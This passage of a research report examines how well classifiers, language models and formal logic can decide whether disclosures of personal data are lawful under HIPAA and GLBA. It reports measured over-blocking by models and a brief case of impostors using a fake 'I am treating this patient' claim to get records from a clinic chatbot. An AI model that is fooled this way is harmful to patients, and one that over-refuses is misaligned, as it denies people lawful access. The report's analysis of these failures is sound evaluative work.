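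A model's own probabilities are not a reliable way to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve from the text alone. If 3% of messages are unlawful, a model that assigns every message a 3% risk is perfectly calibrated. Its scores would put the lowest error rate at 3%, even if a better model could completely separate the lawful texts from the unlawful ones.

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much context a text usually leaves out. It asked language models to check 628 short case descriptions from a GDPR compliance benchmark against the regulation, provision by provision, with "not sure" as a possible answer. Three models found at least one missing or ambiguous factor in 98.6% to 100% of the cases, with an average of about five to seven per case out of a possible 32. For example, a description may record that someone accepted ChatGPT's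 terms and conditions but omit the person's age. If that person is a child under 13 in the EU, the acceptance isn't a valid lawful basis without a guardian's consent.

Many of these gaps don't seem to affect the verdict. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the benchmark on about 92% of the GDPR cases, whereas answering "prohibited" every time would have matched 76%. This supports the objection to some extent, although the people who labelled the cases may have filled the gaps with the same assumptions as the model. GPT-4o-mini had marked facts relevant to the lawful bases in Article 6 as missing in 69% of the cases it got wrong and 40% of those it got right. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such difference. The texts were also descriptions written for a legal assessment, and an outgoing email usually contains much less information about its circumstances.

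Models often fill such gaps with plausible assumptions. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu et al., 2025) describes an insurance agent who sends clients' insurance information to a coworker on Slack. The benchmark labels this inappropriate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled it appropriate, assuming the company followed standard security practices. But the description didn't specify whether the coworker needed the information or whether the company allowed it on Slack.

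When Yi and colleagues gave the model clarifying details, precision (the share of approved disclosures that were appropriate) rose by up to 13.3%, and recall (the share of appropriate disclosures that the model approved) rose by up to 22.3%. They generated these details to simulate what an agent might learn by asking the user or querying a database, so the gains in a real organisation could be smaller.

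On one set of 540 scenarios, an instruction to consider privacy norms, with no added facts, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision from 99% to 100% but cut its recall from 75.2% to 33%. This was much the same effect as lowering the blocking threshold. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may guess better, but an instruction to be careful still doesn't provide missing facts, such as who the coworker is.

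### Where the clues fail

Clues in a text are useful only if they match the facts, and they are weakest when somebody sends an existing text to a new recipient. If the clinic's letter to Dr Chen goes to Maria Lopez's employer by mistake, it still begins "Dear Dr Chen", so a model that infers the recipient from the letter will identify the wrong recipient with high confidence. Misdirected messages are one of the main ways organisations disclose personal data. In Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025), misdirected emails account for 21% of the incidents reported to the UK's data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other type. Emails to the wrong recipient were also the most common type of breach in Guernsey a year later, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*.

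Texts are also shared deliberately. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) follows a chatbot conversation from the company's automated detection system to its review staff and then to the police. The company first processes the user's words to generate a reply, then to identify a risk, and then to decide whether to refer the case. The police may use them to prevent harm and later as evidence for punishment. The company may add account information when it refers the case, but the conversation itself stays the same while its recipient and purpose change. If a classifier labeled the conversation acceptable in the first setting, nothing in the text would justify a different decision in the last.

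False statements are a different problem because the text does describe its context. For example, a clinic's chatbot might have received 1,000 requests containing the sentence "I am treating this patient", of which five were false. The risk that such a request is false is 0.5%, so with a 2% threshold for refusal, the chatbot should release the records. Once outsiders learn that the sentence gets records released, they send 50 more false requests. The risk rises to 55 in 1,050, or 5.2%, and the chatbot should now refuse everyone who uses the sentence, including the 995 real doctors. A filter that relies on the old statistics will keep releasing records to impostors.

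A good model can catch a clumsy impostor, such as a supposed cardiologist who doesn't know common abbreviations, but a careful one can write exactly what a real doctor would write. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of privacy in AI agents, instructs its judge to treat a recipient's title, stated relationship or email domain as relevant context but "not a blank check". To verify the claim, the clinic has to compare it with a record the requester can't edit, such as a staff directory.

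Clues may also lose their meaning when a filter moves to another institution. Let π be the share of unlawful flows at the old institution and π′ the share at the new one. Elkan proves how p(x) changes if this share is the only thing that differs. The result is easiest to read in odds:

p′(x) / (1 − p′(x)) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a text has a 1% chance of being unlawful at a clinic where 3% of flows are unlawful. At an institution where 10% of flows are unlawful, the same text has about a 3.5% chance. If each kind of error is equally harmful at both institutions, and both use a 2% threshold for blocking, the clinic should release the text and the other institution should block it.

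This correction works only if the lawful flows contain the same mix of texts at both institutions, and the unlawful flows do too. Often they won't. One hospital may use a lab-report template only for treating doctors, while another uses the same template for a drug company's research. The template is then good evidence of a lawful flow at the first hospital but poor evidence at the second, and the overall share of unlawful flows isn't enough to calculate the difference. The second hospital would need new examples of its own flows, labeled as lawful or unlawful.

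### Can a model write the access list?

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited task. A language model read each document once and listed its permitted recipients, rather than deciding each request. A policy gate, a deterministic program that permits or refuses flows based on labels and recorded relations, then enforced the list.

The gate takes six inputs. Three describe the requester: their role, the context they are using it in, and the people they are assigned to. The other three come from the document: its sensitivity tier, its list of permitted roles, and the person it is about. The gate refuses the request unless the requester's role is valid in the current context and appears on the document's list. If the document is about an individual, the requester must also be assigned to that person. A doctor can therefore open the lab reports of assigned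 patients but not those of other patients in the clinic. The gate doesn't read the document or the wording of the request, so a persuasive request can't change its decision.

The test used a fictional clinic with 105 documents of 21 types, such as lab reports, insurance claims and performance reviews. The clinic had 24 requesters: ten patients, four doctors, four nurses, two billing specialists, two human resources managers and two IT contractors. Every requester asked for every document, which produced 2,520 flows. With labels written by a person, the gate permitted 259 flows and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirmed that the program worked, so any later error had to come from a label.

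The researchers then replaced the human labels with labels from six language models. They ran one model both with and without extended thinking, making seven configurations. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, as well as definitions of the tiers and roles. It also received guidance, such as to send clinical records to clinical staff and grant only the minimum necessary roles. It did not receive information about who would request the document or which patients each requester was assigned to. The requesters, their assignments and the gate stayed the same.

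| Configuration | Tier matched | Recipient list matched | Wrongful releases | Over-blocks | Decisions that changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
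| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The seven configurations matched the human-written sensitivity tier on 78% to 86% of the documents and the list of permitted recipients on 23% to 80%. To find the source of the wrongful releases, the researchers restored one human-written field at a time and ran the gate again. Every wrongful release came from the recipient list.

The tier was the easier field to label, partly because the models had the document type. For 19 of the 21 types, all documents of that type belonged to a single tier, and these types covered 90 of the 105 documents. A clinic could have used a table of types and tiers to label 86% of the documents correctly without reading them, the same share as the best model.

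Only 259 of the 2,520 flows should have gone through. GPT-5.4's labels wrongly blocked 100 of these (39%), and even GPT-5.4-mini's blocked 26 (10%). Let a be the loss from one over-block. If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad, GPT-5.4's labels have the lowest total loss of the seven sets, at 9 × 50a + 100a = 550a, but refusing every request would lose only 259a. A model-written policy beats total refusal only when a wrongful release is less than about 21 times as bad as an over-block, and at that threshold the best choice is GPT-5.4-mini.

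Thornton and colleagues had each model label all the documents five times from identical inputs. Depending on the model, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from run to run. With Opus 4.8, the number of wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57, so a clinic that used the labels from a single run would have left its policy partly to chance. GPT-5.4 had nine wrongful releases in every run, and its 40 unstable decisions all involved permitted flows. GPT-5.4-nano had only 13 unstable decisions, but nine of them involved forbidden flows. The comparison between companies is unreliable because the OpenAI models ran with randomness turned down wherever possible, while the Anthropic models used their default settings.

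A majority vote over the five runs helped little. It left Opus 4.8 with 33 wrongful releases, one fewer than in its best single run. Sonnet 5 had 66, more than in any of its five runs. Voting removes random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that a model makes most of the time.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can't recover the recipient list, because the document's content doesn't determine it. This is plausible in principle, since two clinics could hold identical lab reports and make different choices about whether nurses may open them. But the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. GPT-5.4-mini matched 80% of the lists and the larger GPT-5.4 only 23%, although both saw the same documents and had the same floor. Much of the difference must come from how the models interpreted the guidance. If the clinic had written out its complete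 policy for each document type, a model or a lookup table might have applied it much more accurately.

The guidance described the patient as someone who "may receive public materials" but didn't mention the patient's own records. A model that followed it literally would leave Maria Lopez off the recipient list for her own lab report, so the gate would always refuse her access, even though HIPAA gives her a right to see it. Thornton and colleagues measure errors against the policy the gate receives and treat the quality of that policy as a separate question.

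Apart from a separate run on court cases, the data was synthetic and came from one imaginary clinic. One person wrote the reference labels, so another expert might have defended some of the decisions counted as model errors. The instability results don't depend on those labels. The 2,520 flows come from only 105 documents, so a single bad label can cause several wrong decisions. All the requesters acted in good faith.

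## Sender, recipient, consent and history written as logic

Six inputs were enough for the fictional clinic's policy gate because its policy was simple, but a statute depends on more facts. One way to find them all is to translate the statute into a logical formula made of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the recipient is this patient's doctor". Anyone can then check each predicate to see whether the text of a message is enough to answer it.

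### Agents, roles and traces

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) designed a logic for expressing norms about information flows. The logic closely follows the theory of Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the paper. Its norms cover who the information is about, how it travels, and what the people involved did before and must do afterwards.

Datta, Blocki and colleagues describe the model behind this logic in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. Agents hold roles, such as patient or doctor, and send each other messages that carry attributes of people, such as Maria Lopez's HbA1c result. The history of these events is called a trace, and it alternates between states and actions. A state records who holds which role and who knows what. Sending a message is an action that changes the state, because the recipient now knows more.

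A norm is a formula that a trace either satisfies or violates. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the formulas use temporal operators:

- *once* A: A was true at some time in the past.
- A *since* B: B was true at some time in the past, and A has been true from then until now.
- *eventually* A: A will be true at some time in the future.
- A *until* B: B will be true at some time in the future, and A is true until then.

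Norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a flow if some condition holds. HIPAA's §164.506(c)(2), which lets a clinic disclose health information for a provider's treatment activities, is one. A negative norm permits a flow *only* if some condition holds. Under §164.508(a)(2), for example, a clinic generally needs the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes. A lawful flow has to satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

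lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ … ∧ Nₖ)

Suppose the clinic sends Maria Lopez's psychotherapy notes to her endocrinologist for her treatment. The flow satisfies the positive norm on treatment, but it fails the negative norm on psychotherapy notes because she hasn't authorized it and no exception applies. That makes it unlawful, since a flow must satisfy every negative norm regardless of how many positive norms it satisfies.

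### One clause, symbol by symbol

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, use a simplified clause modelled on HIPAA. One party may send a person's health information to another only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. In symbols, for all p₁, p₂, m, u, q and t:

send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ purp(m, u) ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ∧ attr_in(t, phi)

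→ [inrole(p₂, doc(q)) ∧ purp_in(u, treatment)] ∨ *once* consents(q, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)))

The part before the arrow specifies which flows the clause governs, and the part after it gives the conditions those flows must meet.

| Predicate | Meaning | Where a clinic can get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| send(p₁, p₂, m) | p₁ sends message m to p₂ | Mail or server log |
| purp(m, u) | m has the purpose label u | The label |
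| tagged(m, q, t) | m has a tag for attribute t of person q | The sender's tag, or a content-based classifier |
| attr_in(t, phi) | t is a kind of protected health information | A fixed list of data types |
| inrole(p₂, doc(q)) | p₂ is q's doctor | Staff and patient records |
| purp_in(u, treatment) | u is a kind of treatment | A person |
| consents(q, …) | q consents to p₁ sending this information to p₂ | Consent records |

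Only the tag concerns what the message says. Garg and colleagues assumed that the sender would attach it in machine-readable form, and they warned that it might not match the content. A separate predicate, contains(m, q, t), means that message m actually contains attribute t of person q. They left this predicate to human input because messages may be in natural language.

This is the predicate that a content-based classifier can supply, and where the technology has improved most since 2011. A current language model can easily tell that the Lopez sentence contains the HbA1c result of someone called Maria Lopez. But q stands for a particular person, not a name, so if the clinic has two patients called Maria Lopez, the program also needs a record number or similar identifier to look up the right doctor and consent form.

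Because the tag comes before the arrow, a missed tag does more damage than a false alarm. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if the classifier overlooks the test result, the clause doesn't apply and the program never checks the recipient. A false alarm only triggers a check of the recipient, the purpose and the consent, which a lawful flow can still pass.

For the same reason, a de-identified message complies no matter who receives it. It contains no protected health information, so the first part of the formula is false. If a message does contain such information, the result depends on the predicates after the arrow, which the classifier does not supply.

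### The Lopez flows

The table below applies the clause to the five disclosures of the Lopez sentence from the start of this report. The tag is the same in every row.

| Recipient | Her doctor? | For treatment? | Earlier consent? | Under the clause | Under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinologist | Yes | Yes | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| Maria Lopez | No | No | No | Forbidden | Permitted, or required |
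| Health insurer, for payment | No | No | No | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Employer | No | No | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Employer, with her authorization | No | No | Yes | Permitted | Permitted if valid |

The clause gives the wrong result in the second and third rows because it omits HIPAA's many other positive norms. Adding one norm for disclosures to the patient and another for payment would correct both rows.

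The last row has a subtler problem. "*Once* consents" stays true forever, so the clause would still permit the disclosure after Maria Lopez had revoked her authorization. A better version is

¬revokes(q, a) *since* consents(q, a)

where a is the disclosure she agreed to. This is true only if she consented at some point and hasn't revoked her consent from then until now. An expiry date needs one more device, an operator that stores the current time so that a later part of the formula can compare it with another time. A program has to get both dates from the consent record.

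### Two whole statutes

In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), DeYoung, Garg and colleagues translated the disclosure requirements of the two statutes into logical formulas. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) governs what banks and other financial institutions do with customers' information. The formulas, together with the legal text and explanations, take up about 120 pages.

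Translating HIPAA into logic produced 84 clauses: 58 positive norms, seven negative norms and 19 exceptions. An exception to a negative norm adds another way to satisfy it. To disclose psychotherapy notes, a clinic can show that the patient authorized the disclosure or, for example, that the therapist who wrote the notes is using them for treatment. An exception to a positive norm adds a condition. A clinic may report domestic violence to the authorities only if it also informs the victim.

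Written as logic, GLBA has five negative norms, ten exceptions and no explicit positive norms. A flow that no clause covers is therefore allowed under GLBA, but it is forbidden under HIPAA. If a filter can't match a message to any clause, blocking it is the right default for a hospital but the wrong one for a bank.

In the HIPAA formula, the test applies separately to each attribute of each person in a message. A letter to the endocrinologist that contains the HbA1c result and an extract from the psychotherapy notes fails because of the extract, even though the result alone would pass. A program that labels the whole letter "health information" would miss this. To apply the test, a program has to find every attribute, which a good classifier can do.

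DeYoung and colleagues found that every HIPAA clause they formalized depends on the "contains" predicate, which they too left for people to judge. Nearly all the clauses also involve a purpose or a belief, such as a hospital's suspicion that a patient died because of a crime. About seven in eight use other predicates that the logic does not define, especially ones that identify document types. A classifier could also help with some of these, because whether a letter is an opt-out notice depends largely on its wording.

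### Deciding with an incomplete log

An organisation rarely has a value for every predicate. Garg and colleagues point out that some predicates need human judgment, some concern the future, some depend on records in another system, and some concern past events that were never logged. They therefore let each predicate be true, false or unknown.

Their algorithm, reduce, takes a log and a policy, replaces every known predicate with its value, and returns the remaining formula, called the residual policy. Since "false and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true, a program can often reach a result without knowing every value.

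For the message to Maria Lopez's employer, the staff records show that the employer isn't her doctor, so the treatment branch is false whatever the purpose was. If the clinic keeps some of its authorizations on paper, the consent branch is unknown, and the residual policy is just whether she consented to this disclosure. For the message to the endocrinologist, with no consent on file, the role condition is true, and the main question left is whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. In both cases, a reviewer only has to establish one specific fact rather than assess the whole message.

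The algorithm can also follow a case over time. In an example by Garg and colleagues, a patient called Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The policy requires the records department to reply as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. After the first run, the residual policy includes a duty to send Alice her record by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The second run leaves three questions for a person:

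- Does the message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7, the only other time in the log before Bob's message?

A language model could now answer the first question, but the answers to the other two depend on the department's workload and files. If the answer to the first is no, Bob's message doesn't count, but the department can still meet the deadline with another message. If a filter blocked Bob's message and nobody sent another, the violation would be detectable only after day 33.

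Garg and colleagues proved that reduce always finishes, that the residual policy is equivalent to the original however the log grows, and that it contains only predicates whose values the log doesn't determine. To finish, the program must use the conditions before the arrow to pick out a finite number of relevant messages from the infinitely many possible ones. A machine must therefore be able to compute those conditions, which is why the clause uses "tagged" there rather than "contains".

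The proofs don't make the log accurate, and a program can't always treat a missing entry as "false". In another example, one party sends a patient's medication data to someone who isn't the patient's doctor, and the log contains no consent. The algorithm can report a violation only if the log is complete up to that time, because the consent might otherwise be recorded somewhere else. If a clinic keeps consent forms on paper, software that treats its database as complete would wrongly report violations by staff.

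The designers intended `reduce` for audits after the event, but it can check each message as it happens if the policy has no subjective predicates or future duties and the program has all the relevant past records. In other cases, the result may be "unknown" when the message is due to go out. DeYoung and colleagues recommend that the system then assume in the sender's favour and leave the check to a later audit, because a doctor in an emergency can't wait for a reviewer. This is reasonable for a hospital's own doctors but harder to defend for a message to an employer, who will already have read it by the time of the audit.

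### How much of HIPAA a machine could check

The 84 HIPAA clauses contain 881 conditions. Garg and colleagues classed 303 of them (34%) as objective, meaning that a program could settle them from logs or by calculation. They judged that another 402 could become objective with "a slight amount of design effort", such as standardizing message formats. That would bring the total to 705 (80%) and leave 176 for people to decide.

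| Conditions in the clause that a program could settle, after the design effort | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The 17 clauses in the first row are the only ones that a program could decide in every case. If another clause has five conditions joined by "and", and a program finds that four are true, the result still depends on the fifth. The program can decide such a clause alone only when it finds a false condition, so settling 80% of the conditions doesn't settle 80% of the disclosures. It does save the reviewer time. Even in the last row, five of the six clauses have just one condition, so a person has only one question to answer for each.

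The figures also give every clause the same weight. A hospital may use the clause on treatment thousands of times a day and the one on suspicious deaths a few times a year. Garg and colleagues note that a more accurate estimate would need real data on how often each clause applies. Datta and colleagues later implemented the reduce algorithm and found it fast enough on simulated logs of realistic size, but they did not test the estimates.

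DeYoung and colleagues had estimated the human effort directly, and they also arrived at 17 clauses, out of 84, that would need none per disclosure. A trained non-expert could quickly check another 30. The remaining 37 would take considerable work by medical or legal experts.

Much of the saving comes from how an organisation arranges its work. A bank's lawyers can approve one annual privacy notice, after which a program only has to confirm that each customer received that exact document. A hospital can give its information desk access only to the patient directory and have it answer only directory requests, so every disclosure from that desk has the same purpose. Neither measure requires a program to understand language. Better language models would still raise some of the estimates, particularly for conditions about a document's type or content.

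### Duties before and after the message

Some disclosures are lawful only if something else happens later. When a patient arrives in a coma, a hospital may list the patient in its directory without first offering a chance to object. Under §164.510(a)(3)(ii), it must then offer that chance as soon as this becomes practicable. DeYoung and colleagues write the duty roughly as

¬practicable *until* the hospital offers the chance to opt out

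with the addition that the duty lapses if an offer never becomes practicable. Nobody can tell from the directory entry, or from any message that quotes it, whether the hospital will keep to this.

The 2006 logic has two notions of compliance for such cases. An action complies weakly if it meets all the conditions about the present and the past, even if it creates duties for later. It complies strongly if there is also at least one possible future in which everyone fulfils those duties. Suppose one of a clinic's policies requires it to notify the patient after every disclosure to the police, while another forbids it to tell patients about such disclosures. A disclosure to the police could comply weakly but never strongly, because the clinic can't obey both policies. Testing for strong compliance can take much more computation, because a program has to search through possible futures. According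 to Barth and colleagues, standard decision procedures for temporal logic can determine whether an action complies and what future requirements it creates. Strong compliance means only that the duties can be fulfilled, so somebody still has to check later that any required notice went out.

Opt-out rules depend on past events. GLBA generally lets a bank share a customer's information with an outside company only if it has told the customer beforehand and given them a chance to refuse. DeYoung and colleagues express this rule with the logical operator "since". Their formula requires that the bank sent the notice at some time y, that the customer has not opted out since y, and that the current time x satisfies x ≥ y + c, where c is long enough for the customer to respond. The quoted provision gives no number for c, so whoever writes the program has to choose one.

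Opt-outs are harder to verify than consent. A bank can prove consent with one document, but to prove that a customer did not opt out, it needs a complete record of everything the customer sent, including letters to a local branch.

A recipient can also learn a fact by combining several messages, none of which contains it. Suppose Maria Lopez has authorized the clinic to confirm her appointments to her employer, but not to disclose any test results. The clinic's chatbot tells the employer that she had the 9 a.m. appointment. Later, answering a different question, it says that the 9 a.m. patient had an HbA1c of 9.2%. A filter that checks each message for a patient's name together with a test result would release both.

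The model of traces can represent this, because each state records what every agent knows, and rules specify which attributes follow from others. To catch the leak, a program would have to apply "contains" to everything the employer has received, not just the latest message. A language model with access to the earlier messages could probably make the connection. But Maria Lopez may have told the employer about the appointment herself, and no log at the clinic would include that conversation.

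### Where the information came from

A disclosure can also be unlawful because of how the sender obtained the information. Under §6802(c) of GLBA, an outside company that receives customer information from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Because the lawfulness of one disclosure depends on the lawfulness of another, hypothetical one, the logical predicate for "may send" appears in its own definition. Such a definition can have several solutions, and DeYoung and colleagues chose the one that permits every flow the law doesn't explicitly rule out.

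Writing the clause as a formula exposed a gap. Suppose a bank sends account data to a marketing firm, which lawfully passes it to a data broker, which wants to sell it to a retailer. The clause restricts only companies that received the data from a financial institution, so it doesn't cover the broker, which received it from the marketing firm. DeYoung and colleagues call this a loophole and propose a definition that follows the whole chain, under which data originated at a bank if the sender received it from the bank or from someone whose data originated there. A program could apply that definition only if every company in the chain kept a record of its source.

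The clause also doesn't specify whether the bank's hypothetical disclosure has to be lawful now or at some earlier time. Writing the clause as a formula requires choosing one, so a program that follows the formula correctly may still apply a reading of the law that a court would reject.

Health law has a similar rule about origin. The US regulations at 42 CFR Part 2 protect records from federally assisted programmes that diagnose or treat substance use disorders. HHS amended them in 2024 and required compliance by 16 February 2026. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital that receives the records under this consent may generally pass them on as HIPAA allows, but their use in legal proceedings against the patient requires the patient's specific consent or a court order.

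Suppose a hospital's file says "Maria Lopez takes buprenorphine for opioid use disorder", and a lawyer who is suing her sends the hospital a subpoena. If the sentence came from her family doctor, who isn't covered by Part 2, only HIPAA applies. HIPAA lets a hospital answer some subpoenas without the patient's permission or a court order if the party seeking the records gives certain assurances. If the sentence came from a treatment programme that is covered by Part 2, the hospital can't release it on the subpoena alone. The sender, recipient, subject, purpose and wording are the same in both cases.

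As a formula, this is a negative norm with a predicate for origin:

from_programme(m, q, t) ∧ for_use_against(m, q) → consents_to_use(q, m) ∨ court_order(m)

A classifier can recognise that the sentence is about addiction treatment, but not which office first wrote it. Part 2 requires a programme that discloses records with consent to attach a notice and either a copy of the consent or an explanation of its scope, so the hospital knows the origin when the records arrive. But the hospital doesn't have to store them separately from its other records. If a member of staff copies the sentence into a general summary without the notice, a program reading the summary later can't determine the origin from the words. The program could withhold every mention of buprenorphine, but it would then also withhold the family doctor's notes, which the hospital may be free, or even obliged, to disclose.

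## Purpose and belief as conditions of lawful disclosure

A hospital can record where a sentence came from, who treats the patient and which forms she has signed, but the purpose of a disclosure may leave no record because it is part of what somebody intends. Suppose Maria Lopez's endocrinologist, who also gives paid talks for a drug company, asks the clinic for her HbA1c result. HIPAA permits the disclosure if he wants to adjust her treatment, but the clinic generally needs her written authorization if he wants the company to advertise to her. In both cases, the sender, recipient, patient and wording are the same, and the staff directory lists him as her doctor.

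Software has mostly assumed the purpose of a disclosure without checking it. Some systems attach purposes to job roles, so that anything a doctor opens counts as treatment, and others rely on a label that the sender types in. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing objected that these methods lacked an explanation of how to choose the right label. They proposed a definition of purpose that an auditor could test.

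### Purpose as part of a plan

On their account, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that best serves that purpose, even if the plan fails. For example, a scan that finds nothing was still for diagnosis if the doctor ordered it to reach a diagnosis.

In their main example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice he owns, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He says the transfer was for diagnosis, which would make it treatment under HIPAA. The hospital's auditor notices that he also profits from the referral.

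Whether to believe him depends on the circumstances. If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the transfer can't have been for diagnosis, because the practice works only on X-rays. If the X-ray already showed the problem, the transfer added nothing. But requiring the transfer to be necessary would be too strict. A doctor who could either consult a specialist or order an MRI scan needs neither one in particular, yet whichever he chooses is for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore ask whether the action was redundant, meaning that the same sequence of actions without it would have served the purpose at least as well.

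To make "best serves" precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- states, such as "X-ray taken, problem visible";
- actions, such as taking an X-ray, sending the record or making a diagnosis;
- transitions, which give the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward r(s, a), which measures how far action a in state s serves the purpose;
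- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

A plan assigns an action to every state. The best plan has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i.

In the physician's example, the X-ray gives a clear answer 90% of the time. Otherwise, he has to send the X-ray to his practice, whose test works 80% of the time. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and everything else has a reward of 0. In the table, γ is 0.9, and the last two rows are invented alternatives.

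| After the X-ray | Best value without sending | Value of sending | Does sending serve treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem visible | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | No |
| Problem not visible | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | Yes |
| Problem visible, but a second opinion would make the diagnosis worth 15 | 12 | 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 | Yes |
| Problem not visible, but the hospital has an MRI scanner that finds it 95% of the time | 0.9 × 0.95 × 12 = 10.26 | 8.64 | No |

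The physician could send the same record in the second and fourth rows, which differ in whether the hospital has a scanner. A model that can read X-rays might well tell the first row from the second, since the image is part of the record. To make the other distinctions, it would need to know what equipment the hospital has and how well each test works.

Discounting rules out a needless transfer before the diagnosis, because the transfer delays the reward, but it doesn't rule out one made afterwards, which has no effect on the reward. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop", and reject any optimal plan if another optimal plan does the same things but stops sooner.

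### What behaviour can prove

Now suppose the physician wants profit and earns 9 from each transfer. If the log shows a visible problem and a transfer before the diagnosis, the auditor has found a violation, because no best plan for treatment contains those steps under the original assumption that second opinions add nothing. If the problem wasn't visible, the transfer is consistent with both profit and treatment, so the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

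Their numbers don't support their further claim that one complete plan could be the best for both purposes. Out of 100 patients, a doctor who cared only about profit would refer all 100, including those with clear X-rays, while a doctor planning for treatment would refer about ten. An auditor with many cases could therefore catch the first doctor, but not one who refers only the ten unclear cases and does it for the fee.

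What the auditor learns also depends on how the policy is worded:

| Policy | Behaviour fits the named purpose | Behaviour doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| "Only for treatment" | Inconclusive | Violation |
| "Not for profit" | Inconclusive | Compliance |

Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" policy, because another purpose could usually explain the same actions. They see this as a minor problem, since a doctor who passes the audit still acts as an honest doctor would. They advise auditors to concentrate on behaviour that fits a forbidden purpose and no permitted one. This makes sense for a referral, which ends once the patient has a diagnosis, but it is less reassuring when information is disclosed to an outsider, who keeps it and can use it again.

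The method is also hard to apply, because the auditor must model every action the person could have taken and its probable results. It assumes that people plan perfectly, so a tired doctor who refers a clear X-ray out of excessive caution looks like a violator. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is unrealistic.

This approach may work better for writing procedures in advance. One simulation modeled a regional exchange of medical records in which a physician could spend time reading a patient's record or studying general medical literature. When each patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to need the physician, reading the record counted as being for treatment only if it helped about 9,700 times as much as studying. An exchange could turn this into a rule that physicians read a record only when that patient is much more likely than average to seek care. A program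 could enforce a version of that rule by checking the appointment book, without having to determine the physician's purpose.

### How people understand "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also checked their definition against ordinary usage. They offered 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 50 cents each to judge four short stories. In every story, a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows sharing only for the patient's treatment. The stories differ in whether the case worker's sole goal is to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and in whether the specialist succeeds in treating the patient.

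They received 207 completed surveys and excluded 20 people who got more than one factual question wrong. The table gives the share of the remaining 187 who thought the case worker had obeyed the policy.

| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Cutting costs | 24% | 17% |

The goal mattered far more than the outcome. This counts against the rival view in earlier work that an action is for a purpose only if it advances that purpose. When the goal was to cut costs, the outcome had a small but statistically significant effect (24% versus 17%).

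The stories mention plans explicitly, which may have prompted people to think in those terms. They also state the case worker's goal as a fact, which is why respondents could agree so readily. An auditor, or a filter applied to the outgoing record, would have to determine that goal.

### From actions to the use of information

Some policies restrict what a person may do with information they already have. Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended the account to these cases in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013). Their example is an advertising network that promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. The network's database returns gender as part of a larger record, so a log of its lookups doesn't show whether it used gender.

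The network can show one of three advertisements. The first earns 9 with women and 3 with men, the second earns 7 with everyone, and the third earns 3 with women and 9 with men. If the network looks up the visitor's gender, it can always earn 9, or 8.1 after a discount of 0.9 for the extra step. If it doesn't know the gender and half the visitors are women, the first and third advertisements each earn 6 on average, so the second is best.

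The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner can't see the state directly but updates its beliefs about it after each observation. To model a ban on using gender, Tschantz and colleagues merge all observations that differ only in gender, so the planner must choose as if it couldn't tell them apart. A network that keeps its promise not to use gender shows everyone the second advertisement.

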